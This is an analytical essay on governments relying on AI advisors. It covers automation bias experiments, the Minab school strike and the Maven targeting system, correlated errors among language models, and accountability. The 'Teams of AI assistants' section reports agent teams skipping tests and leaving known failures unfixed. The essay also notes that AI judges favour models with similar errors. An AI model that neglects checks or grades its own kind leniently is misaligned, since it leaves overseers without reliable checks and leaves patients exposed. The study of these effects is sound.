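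Knowing a little about AI may make overreliance worse. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task. Participants judged from an image whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then could change their answer after seeing a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People who knew somewhat more relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A minister who has attended a few briefings on AI may therefore be more likely to rely on it too much than one who has never used it, although the participants were members of the general public and the task took seconds.

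### Adopting a chatbot's wrong answer

The clearest recent experiments are in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), where 1,372 participants solved puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants worked alone, and others could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

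Participants consulted the chatbot on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Consulting the chatbot also made participants more confident, even when its advice had led them to a wrong answer.

The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that participants accepted wrong answers nearly as often as correct ones, 80% of the time compared with 93%. Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking* gives a lower figure for wrong answers across all three experiments, with participants accepting faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruling it 19.7%.

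Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny in place of one's own judgment. They distinguish it from handing a well-defined task to a tool, as an accountant does with a calculator. A cabinet that has its advisor add up hospital admissions is handing over a task of this kind. It surrenders its judgment if it also lets the advisor decide whether those admissions justify closing the airports and nobody examines the reasoning.

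Surrender to the chatbot could be reasonable in this experiment. Access raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong, so it would have raised average accuracy as long as the chatbot was right more than about 38% of the time. Current models do far better than that on such puzzles. The break-even point would be higher for people who could already solve most of the puzzles, and officials with real expertise are in a similar position. The problem is that people accepted right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate.

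The second experiment added time pressure. An accurate chatbot made up for some of the accuracy people lost by hurrying, but a faulty one still made them less accurate. In the third, the researchers paid participants for each correct answer and told them after each question whether they had been right. That seemed to reduce surrender without ending it. A cabinet has plenty of incentive to be right, but it doesn't get such immediate feedback on its decisions.

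Participants surrendered more often if they trusted AI more, scored lower on reasoning ability or enjoyed hard thinking less. Ministers may well do better than the average participant, but they would be answering harder questions, often on subjects they know less well than their staff do. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice become less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they are paid for accuracy. This matters in a crisis because a cabinet that doesn't know how a virus spreads is often better off admitting it and choosing a measure it can reverse.

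### Officials and soldiers

Most of these participants were students or members of the public, and the few tests on professionals have had mixed results. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that ordinary people gave more weight to a forecast when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. US national security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

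Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) did not find the automation bias they expected in public decisions. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* describes three experiments in the Netherlands in which people decided which teacher's contract a school should not renew. Participants saw a prediction of each teacher's performance along with evidence that contradicted it. They followed the prediction no more often when it came from an algorithm than from human experts. This doesn't rule out overreliance, because participants could have given too much weight to both.

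In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow the advice when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority, whatever its source. The two researchers call this selective adherence. A minister who follows an AI advisor only when it confirms their existing view would make the same decisions without it, but could now claim that an impartial system agreed.

The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm helped the tax authority wrongly accuse thousands of families of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but it would mean that their trust became better calibrated only after families had been harmed, and the effect might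 fade.

Soldiers sometimes have only a minute to decide, which was not true of any of the civil servants. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile system classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to respond. They fired, killing both airmen. A British board of inquiry noted that crews were trained to react quickly and trust the system, and that the system would probably have reclassified the jet if they had waited. There seems to be no published experiment on ministers or their advisers with a few hours to decide, the case that matters most here.

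### Handing over value judgments

Calibrated trust is easiest to define when an answer is right or wrong. Whether to accept 200 more deaths to save the tourist season is partly a question of values, so a cabinet cannot tell from an AI's record of accuracy how much to rely on its answer.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of reliance in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Researchers at Anthropic led the study and used Claude itself to rate each conversation for three risks: that the AI would distort the user's picture of reality, that the user would leave moral judgments to it, and that the user would hand over decisions and actions that depend on personal values.

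Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate and severe cases together made up roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about society and culture, but less than 1% of those about software. In some of the worst cases, users sent messages that the AI had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

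In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up ratings than usual. The risk also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the cause is unclear, and the mix of users who left ratings may have changed.

These figures are weak evidence of how often governments surrender their judgment. They come from private users of one company's product, and an automated rater can't observe users' values or what happened after the conversation ended. Sharma, McCain and colleagues also stress that deference is often fine, as when a patient follows a doctor's advice. But the pattern across fields is discouraging for cabinets, whose questions depend on values far more than software questions do. In one of the study's examples, a citizen who is short of time has an AI write a public comment on a plan to clear a forest. If the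 comment misstates the citizen's position, the citizen has acted against their own values without changing their mind.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The research group Airwars identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*). Iranian officials put the toll at 175 or more.

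American databases listed the school's site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps. The site had once been part of the base next door, but walls and separate entrances had apparently cut it off by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. These details come from a Bloomberg investigation published in September, as summarised in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026).

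One American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, and the notes never reached the people who planned the strike. The New York Times (2026) reported from the preliminary findings that officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

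The record then went into the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built to combine intelligence from many sources and speed up strike planning. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Maven also takes in some data from large language models such as Claude. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Bloomberg reports that the Minab site was entered into Maven with other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day.

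American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks, but that one person using Maven can now do it in four hours (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Assuming eight-hour workdays, that cuts planning time from about four person-hours per strike to about 14 seconds. This doesn't mean that anyone judged the school in 14 seconds, because verifying a target is a separate job that other people should have done before the strike was planned. But officials told Bloomberg that the pace left less time for additional confirmations.

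The same officials said some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven. Some users expected it to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is unclear why. Similarly, students in the simulated flight missed problems because the aid had not alerted them. Suppose 20 of 1,000 target records are out of date. If a system flags 90% of outdated records, staff who assume that unflagged records are current will miss two. If it doesn't check for outdated records, the lack of a warning is no evidence that a record is current, and staff may miss all 20.

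Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. The additions show that such a check was feasible. But staff now have a reason to expect a warning, so to calibrate their trust they need to know how often the system fails to give one.

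### How much Maven contributed

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the public evidence comes mostly from anonymous officials who spoke to journalists. An officer from outside Central Command investigated and submitted findings in April, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays reporting by CNN. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections. Who should answer for the strike is a separate dispute. Washington has not publicly accepted responsibility, and UN investigators have found reasonable grounds to believe the United States committed a war crime.

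AI was arguably a minor cause. The database had the site wrong years before the war and people had failed to correct it, so the error did not originate with Maven. Semafor's sources blame humans, and its report adds that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite photographs. Staff working more slowly from the same record might have chosen the same building.

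CNN's reporting also suggests that some of the haste was deliberate. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials had repeatedly warned of the need to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that senior commanders ignored such warnings for the sake of "expediency". Knowingly going ahead with old records is a different mistake from trusting software too much, but both could have happened, at different levels of the command.

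The Pentagon had also weakened a human check that might have caught the error. Its teams for reducing civilian harm had shrunk by roughly 90% over several years, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody on those teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch.

On the other hand, Maven made the pace possible. Without it, planners could hardly have prepared so many strikes so fast, and commanders would have had to either launch fewer strikes on the first day or start later. Some of the time it saved could have gone into checking, but most of it seems to have gone into hitting more targets. Maven's recommendation only repeated what the database already contained, so its largest contribution was probably the speed, along with some users' belief in a safeguard that did not exist.

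Some targeting experts want software to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a human reviewer, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. This added automation would very likely have prevented the strike. But there is little evidence yet that AI has made targeting safer overall. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no sign that early American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia reduced civilian harm. More than 100,000 personnel now use Maven, according to Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, so even a rare misunderstanding of what it checks could recur often.

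### Recommending targets and advising a cabinet

Sankar denies that AI picks targets and says people run the targeting process. In structure, this resembles a cabinet with an AI advisor, because the system recommends and somebody with authority approves. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that such approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

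The two jobs differ a lot in other ways. Staff who approve targets work through a long list of similar items, giving each one little attention. A cabinet usually considers one decision at a time and argues about it, often with a minister in the room who wants the advice to be wrong. Whether a building is a school is a fact that someone can look up, while the right length for a flight suspension depends partly on what the cabinet cares about. The cabinet can also reverse a flight suspension the next morning.

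These differences should make automation bias less likely in a cabinet than in a targeting cell, at least while ministers and their staff still practise forming their own judgments, but they don't remove it. Torpey describes another episode, in which a special operations analyst received a false report from a chatbot that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. The US military nearly boarded the ship. That single high-stakes claim was much more like the advice a cabinet receives than like one line in a list of a thousand targets.

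A cabinet can also repeat the mistake that some of Maven's users made. Ministers deciding about the pneumonia outbreak might assume that their AI advisor had checked whether the hospital reports were current, when it had only summarised them. The health minister could check this by having someone phone the hospitals, which would take perhaps twenty minutes.

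## Shared errors: many decision-makers using the same advice

An AI advisor could be honest, free of outside influence and more accurate than any of the people it advises, and still make them worse at deciding together, because it can cause correlated errors. Errors are correlated when several advisors or decision-makers make them together more often than chance would produce. Ministers can outvote a colleague who makes a mistake, but if they all rely on the same wrong advice, they all make the same mistake and nobody is likely to object.

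### Why a group can outperform its members

The French mathematician Condorcet proved his jury theorem in 1785 for yes-or-no questions with a right answer. If every voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently, a majority vote is more reliable than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

Suppose eleven ministers vote on whether the new pneumonia spreads from person to person, and each is right 70% of the time. If they err independently, it is unusual for six or more to be wrong at once, so the majority is right about 92% of the time. The theorem also implies that the majority does worse than a single minister when each is wrong more often than right. If each were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right about 25% of the time.

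Now suppose all eleven follow an AI advisor that is right 80% of the time. Each minister's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. But all eleven now vote the same way, so the group is also right 80% of the time, and its wrong decisions rise from 8 in 100 to 20 in 100. A minister who looked only at their own record would see no reason to stop using the advisor.

The damage starts before a majority copies the advice:

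| Ministers who copy the advisor | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92% |
| 1 or 2 | 93% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 4 | 86% |
| 5 | 82% |
| 6 or more | 80% |

The advisor helps slightly when it has the weight of one or two votes, and hurts when it has more.

Real ministers don't err independently even without AI, because they read the same briefings and often belong to the same party. But Krishna Ladha showed in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes* (1992) that a majority vote is still more accurate than the average member if the votes are only weakly correlated. A cabinet whose members share most of their errors might be right as a group only 75% of the time, so it would gain by following the advisor. Any of these cabinets would gain from an advisor that was right 95% of the time. The advice does harm when it replaces judgments that were independent and,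 taken together, better than the advisor's.

### The limits of a second opinion

Checking one AI advisor's answer with another helps less when both tend to be wrong on the same questions. Suppose two advisors are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions. If they err independently, they are both wrong 1% of the time. If the second is wrong in 60% of the cases where the first is, they are both wrong 6% of the time.

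| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both advisors are wrong | 1% | 6% |
| The advisors disagree | 18% | 8% |
| They are wrong, given that they agree | 1.2% | 6.5% |

The second advisor contradicts nine out of ten of the first one's mistakes if their errors are independent, but only four out of ten if they share errors. Consulting it still helps in the second case, since agreement lowers the chance of error from 10% to 6.5%, but a cabinet that assumed independence would put that chance at about 1%. Advisors with shared errors also disagree less often, so they may look more trustworthy.

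### How often language models err together

Different language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Agreement was higher among models from the same company, and also among accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) studied 130 models and also found more agreement among more accurate ones, after adjusting for the agreement that high accuracy alone would produce. It also found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, which makes one AI a weaker check on another.

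The pattern persists in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers to a prompt. On one benchmark, each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

A formula from survey statistics converts such overlap into a number of independent votes. If *n* advisors have an average error correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors, their votes carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. The correlation among those three models was 0.56, so their votes were equivalent to 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4, independent votes. The formula shows why adding similar advisors soon stops helping, since at that correlation even a thousand would be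 equivalent to fewer than two independent votes. It doesn't predict how accurate a majority will be.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine somewhat older models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Together, the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, whereas the majority vote of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

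Some of this overlap comes from questions that would mislead anyone, but difficulty explained only a small part of the gap in Kohli's main test. By a rougher estimate, panels of human annotators were equivalent to four to six independent votes. Replacing people with AI advisors could therefore make a group's judgments somewhat less independent.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so on about 14% of them the vote was wrong even though some model had the right answer.

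All the advisors may also fail together more often than comparisons of pairs suggest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all missed the same 5.2% of problems on a mathematics test, over twice the rate that their pairwise correlations predicted. This finding rests on only 17 problems, and mistakes in the answer key would produce the same pattern. Chen also found that models were all wrong much more often when they had to write their own answers to science questions instead of choosing from a list. This result matters more for cabinets, because ministers rarely have a list that is sure to contain the right answer.

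Choosing advisors from different companies reduces shared errors a little. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.68 between one model's repeated answers to the same question, 0.52 between models of the same family, and 0.47 between models of different families. But using a different company's model doesn't reliably make errors more independent. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from a different family shared as many errors with the model it was checking as a checker from the same family did.

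Measuring which models err differently works better. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that panels selected for measured diversity gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable panels on all ten benchmarks. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five weaker open models to six leading ones doubled the independent information, from the equivalent of 1.9 independent votes to 3.8. The larger panel was still slightly less accurate on one benchmark than a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok, because some of the extra votes were wrong.

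### When a better shared tool lowers the total

Sharing a tool can also hurt decision-makers who act separately, without a vote. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for two firms that each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that ranks them more accurately. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

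Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, and an algorithm wrongly ranks the best candidate last. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the other two. If each firm makes its own ranking, the second to choose has a chance to notice the best candidate if the first firm did not. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under fairly general conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm should adopt whatever the other does, even though the two would hire better people in total if neither used it.

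Governments face a similar choice when they fund vaccine research. If they all use the same advisor and it underrates the design that would have worked, they may all fund other designs. Governments also learn less from one another when they all adopt the same policy, because none of them can see what the alternative would have done.

The effect may be small. It requires an algorithm only moderately better than people, since a nearly perfect one would find the best candidates for both firms. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studied a related hiring market, found that the total loss is limited, and concluded that the risk to overall welfare there does not seem grave.

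The losses may still fall heavily on particular people. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, twenty firms ranked applicants using randomly assigned language models, and each interviewed its top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of those applicants were presumably weak and would have been rejected even by accurate rankings, so this comparison overstates the effect of shared errors. But a refugee or small company refused by one agency would be less likely to get a different answer from the next if both agencies used similar advisors.

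### Teams of AI assistants

A government might hope to get several opinions by building its advisor from many assistants, like the 32 that serve the Emirati Cabinet. Two recent studies suggest that such teams have their own problems, even when each assistant is competent.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same work to a single AI agent and to a team of nine (a project manager and eight programmers), all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how many cases to miss.

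The teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 1 and 5 points with two less capable models. In another task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A government therefore can't infer how a team will behave from how capable its members are.

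Most of the gap in the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, so they discovered fewer of its failures, and they were less likely to fix the ones they found. These three behaviours statistically accounted for about 84% of the gap. The link between these behaviours and the gap was weaker in the recommender task.

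Letting the agents chat or review one another's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined written safety requirements with a safety lead, one agent with the duty and authority to fix problems anywhere in the project. This worked well on both tasks, though it only partly closed the gap for one model on the recommender.

In that study the agents at least shared a goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each served a different user but drew on the same limited resource. They ran 77 scenarios in four settings, using up to five models, and compared these teams with a single coordinator that served everyone. The results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings were:

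| Setting and measure | Separate agents that could exchange messages | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget: share of the best possible value | 30% | 64% |
| Software changes before a deadline: share of the best possible value | 81% | 92% |
| Urgent clinic patients booked in time, when the facts arrived over several calls | 70% | 85% |

In the fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured a user's special request about twice as often. More agents could make things worse. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10% as the number of teams sharing the computing budget grew from four to sixteen.

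Often the agents had the information they needed but didn't act on it. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 agents failed to book a clinic patient whose details arrived in pieces, some agent had every relevant fact by the end. The best remedy varied by setting. Stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. For the personal assistants, blocking an agent from placing the order until it had read its messages helped most.

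Neither study tested policy advice, and the first used only Claude models. But they suggest a cabinet should ask who checks the combined recommendation. If one assistant estimates the cost of suspending flights and another estimates the infections prevented, both may do their parts correctly without anyone noticing that they assumed different lengths of suspension. If each ministry's assistant bids separately for the same emergency fund, the money may go to whichever bids first.

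Appointing a lead fixes this kind of failure but makes the group depend on one judgment, so it makes sense to use a single coordinator for dividing up work or money and separate advisors for estimating what is true. Even when dividing up work, agents can do worse when they all have the same information. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents running one model completed an average of 6 out of 8 jobs. Showing all nine the same number lowered the average to 5.1, while showing each a different number raised it to 7.25. A second model also did better with different numbers but no worse with a shared one, and a third model's choices didn't change.

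### Financial crises

Banks and investment funds are the best-developed example of institutions harming one another by reacting in the same way. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) argues that AI would make crises faster and more severe, because institutions would process information better, rely on common data and react more quickly. The underlying weaknesses, such as heavy borrowing and a shortage of cash, predate AI.

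When a shock hits, each institution has to decide whether to pull out or stay. Suppose ten funds own the same bond. A fund that sells at once gets $100. If it waits and the others wait too, it gets $105. If it waits while the others sell, it gets $60. A fund should sell if it thinks the chance of a general sell-off is above 11%, the point at which waiting also yields $100 on average.

If the funds use different advisors, their estimates might range from 2% to 20%, so a few funds sell, others hold or buy, and the price steadies. But if all ten use the same advisor and its estimate moves from 10% to 12%, they all sell within minutes. The sell-off then seems to confirm the forecast, although it happened because the funds acted on it. The advice was reasonable for each fund individually, so an audit of any one fund might find nothing wrong.

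The funds can act alike even with different advisors, if those advisors interpret the market in similar ways. Danielsson's lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describe how one system withdraws money, which moves prices, and other systems treat the price change as information and withdraw too. The withdrawal takes minutes to hours, while the authorities' policy response takes days to weeks.

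Shared AI can also calm a market. If the common model predicts that a shock is survivable, every institution may hold or buy, and the shock passes. Danielsson worries that a model is least reliable in rare crises, because it has little data on them. Supervisors are likely to use the same few models as the banks they supervise, so they may miss the same risks. When every bank then reports the same reassuring assessment, supervisors may take the agreement as evidence that the assessment is right.

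Much of this is still theory, and neither source describes a financial crisis caused by modern AI. But the same mechanism has operated with simpler technology. Automated selling contributed to the crash of 19 October 1987, and in August 2007 funds with the same trading strategies lost money as they all sold at once.

If health ministries in twenty countries ask similar AI advisors about a medicine that might become scarce, each may be told to stockpile it. That advice is sensible for each country alone, but if they all follow it, they will cause the shortage. More accurate advice about the medicine wouldn't solve this. The advisors would have to account for other governments receiving the same recommendation, and the governments would need a way to agree on how to share the supply.

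### Goldhaber's case for shared advice

It sometimes helps if everyone reaches the same conclusion. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Ben Goldhaber argues that shared advice could let humanity avoid an uncontrolled intelligence explosion. His argument applies if people turn to AI advisors, the advisors deserve this trust because they use reliable methods for finding the truth, and those methods are similar enough that people and advisors can trust one another's reasoning. If an intelligence explosion is dangerous, these advisors would tell everyone so, and people could coordinate around the advice.

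Goldhaber describes two ways this might happen. Among the public, each person would learn from their advisor what they stand to lose, and that nearly everyone else has a similarly good advisor and is probably reaching the same conclusion. People who had kept quiet because they thought they were alone would then speak up, and a large majority across many countries could stop the race. Among governments, good advice would help rivals understand the dangers of moves such as sabotaging one another's AI systems, and design ways to verify an agreement.

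The argument is strongest when rivals want to cooperate but doubt each other. In what game theorists call a stag hunt, for example, two countries can each pause or race. If both pause, each gets 10 points. A country that races gets 6 whatever the other does, and one that pauses alone gets nothing. Each country should therefore pause if it thinks the other is more than 60% likely to pause. If each thinks the chance is 50%, both race, although both would prefer a joint pause. If each then learns that the other's advisor has reached the same conclusion about the danger, their estimates might rise to 80%, and both would pause. Conflicting advice from twenty separate advisors could make this harder, even if the advisors were accurate on average.

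Shared advice is much less useful if a country would get 12 points by racing while the other pauses. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country scores higher by racing, whatever the other does. Both countries could understand the situation perfectly and still race. To avoid this, they would need inspections or penalties that change the payoffs, though advisors might help design these measures.

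Goldhaber opposes building advisors to favour a pause, because fixing the answer beforehand would destroy the trust that coordination needs. The essay also lists serious doubts. Advisors may flatter people's existing beliefs, and developers have a reason to play down catastrophic risks. It may be too hard to verify that strategic advice is wise, or to distinguish truthful systems from those whose makers only claim they are truthful. Relying on advisors could gradually take decisions away from people, and building trustworthy advisors may take longer than building more powerful AI. A follow-up, *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, adds that some groups may listen to cautious models while others race ahead, which could turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

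The largest gap in the argument is that two rivals who trust advisors with the same blind spot can agree on a mistake as easily as on the truth. If no country dissents, nobody may discover the mistake. Goldhaber's condition that the methods be reliable is meant to rule this out, but the measurements of correlated errors show how hard it is to confirm reliability by comparing one advisor with another.

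Rivals could get much of the benefit by sharing standards while keeping their evidence separate, as scientists do when different laboratories repeat an experiment. Two governments might agree on how to test whether an AI system is dangerous, then run the tests with their own staff and models. If they reached the same result, each would have reason to believe it and to expect the other to act on it.

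### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between advisors supports a conclusion only to the extent that they would probably have disagreed if it were false. Suppose three AI advisors all estimate that 900 infected travellers have landed. If all three used the same hospital reports, their agreement suggests that they did the arithmetic correctly, but they would also have agreed if the reports were out of date. If one used hospital reports, another used tests of wastewater from aircraft, and the third used figures from the country where the outbreak began, they would have been much less likely to reach the same wrong figure.

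A cabinet's staff can check for a common source by asking each AI advisor which documents its answer depends on, then removing any shared document and asking again. This won't expose errors that come from shared training data. To estimate how common those are, staff can ask all the advisors a few hundred past questions with known answers and count how often they get the same ones wrong. Hossain and colleagues recommend a similar check with a small set of trusted examples. Testing on past questions works less well for an unprecedented crisis, because few past questions resemble it.

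Staff shouldn't treat one advisor's consistency as a substitute for independent advice. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers to science and mathematics questions and found that when a model gave the same answer repeatedly, this was only a weak sign that the answer was right. It was least useful for the most consistent leading model. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) found a similar problem across models. Three models agreed with one another about why students had made mistakes in mathematics more than any of them agreed with human experts.

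Agreement between AI advisors is stronger evidence when they would be expected to disagree. If an American and a Chinese model both recommend a concession that their own governments dislike, national bias probably doesn't explain the agreement, but similar training data could still have led both models to the same error.

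## Accountability when officials defer to AI

Suppose the cabinet suspends flights because its AI advisor ranked that option first, and laboratory tests later show that the patients all caught the illness from poultry. The suspension has cost $30 million, and members of parliament want to know why the government ordered it. The prime minister can truthfully answer that the advisor recommended it, but that doesn't explain why suspension looked better than testing passengers, or which hospital reports the ranking relied on. If nobody in government can explain this, parliament can't tell whether the cabinet was unlucky or made a mistake it will repeat.

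*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an official, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Error correction depends most on the explanation, because a government can't fix a mistake whose cause it doesn't know. A minister who resigns without explaining a decision has faced consequences, but the next minister doesn't learn what went wrong.

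### Many hands, responsibility gaps and crumple zones

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. An AI advisor adds more people to the process. In the flights case, a developer trained the model, a procurement officer chose it, ministry staff selected the hospital reports, and the prime minister signed the order. Investigators face a similar problem over the strike on the school in Minab. Thompson wanted to judge individual officials by what they contributed and whether they had a good excuse, such as ignorance that wasn't their own fault, rather than blame only the person at the top or the organisation as a whole.

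Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that when a machine learns, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible for what it does. We normally hold a manufacturer or operator responsible for a machine because they can predict and control its behaviour. If that behaviour depends on what the machine has learned, neither may have enough control to deserve the blame. The gap is probably narrower for an AI advisor than for a machine that acts alone, because officials can reject the advisor's recommendation. Whoever chose to rely on a system whose behaviour they couldn't predict can also be held responsible for that choice.

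Blame can also fall on the wrong person, whom Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a nearby person who had little control takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts attributed it largely to operator error, although an indicator light had suggested to the operators that a stuck-open valve was closed. In the flights case, the crumple zone might be a junior official who forwarded the advisor's ranking at 6 p.m. and had neither the time nor the data to check it.

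### Signing without deciding

The official who signs a decision may have had little influence over it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. If the superior succeeds, she chooses for herself. If she fails and the subordinate succeeds, she approves the subordinate's recommendation, because some of the other projects are terrible and she cannot tell which.

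If the superior becomes informed with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, the subordinate's recommendation determines the decision with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Suppose a minister signs 50 decisions a week but has time to form her own view on only five, so *E* is 0.1, and her AI advisor has an informed recommendation 95% of the time, so *e* is 0.95. The advice then determines about 43 of the 50 decisions. If she couldn't assess any of the files, she would still sign all 50 decisions without really making any of them.

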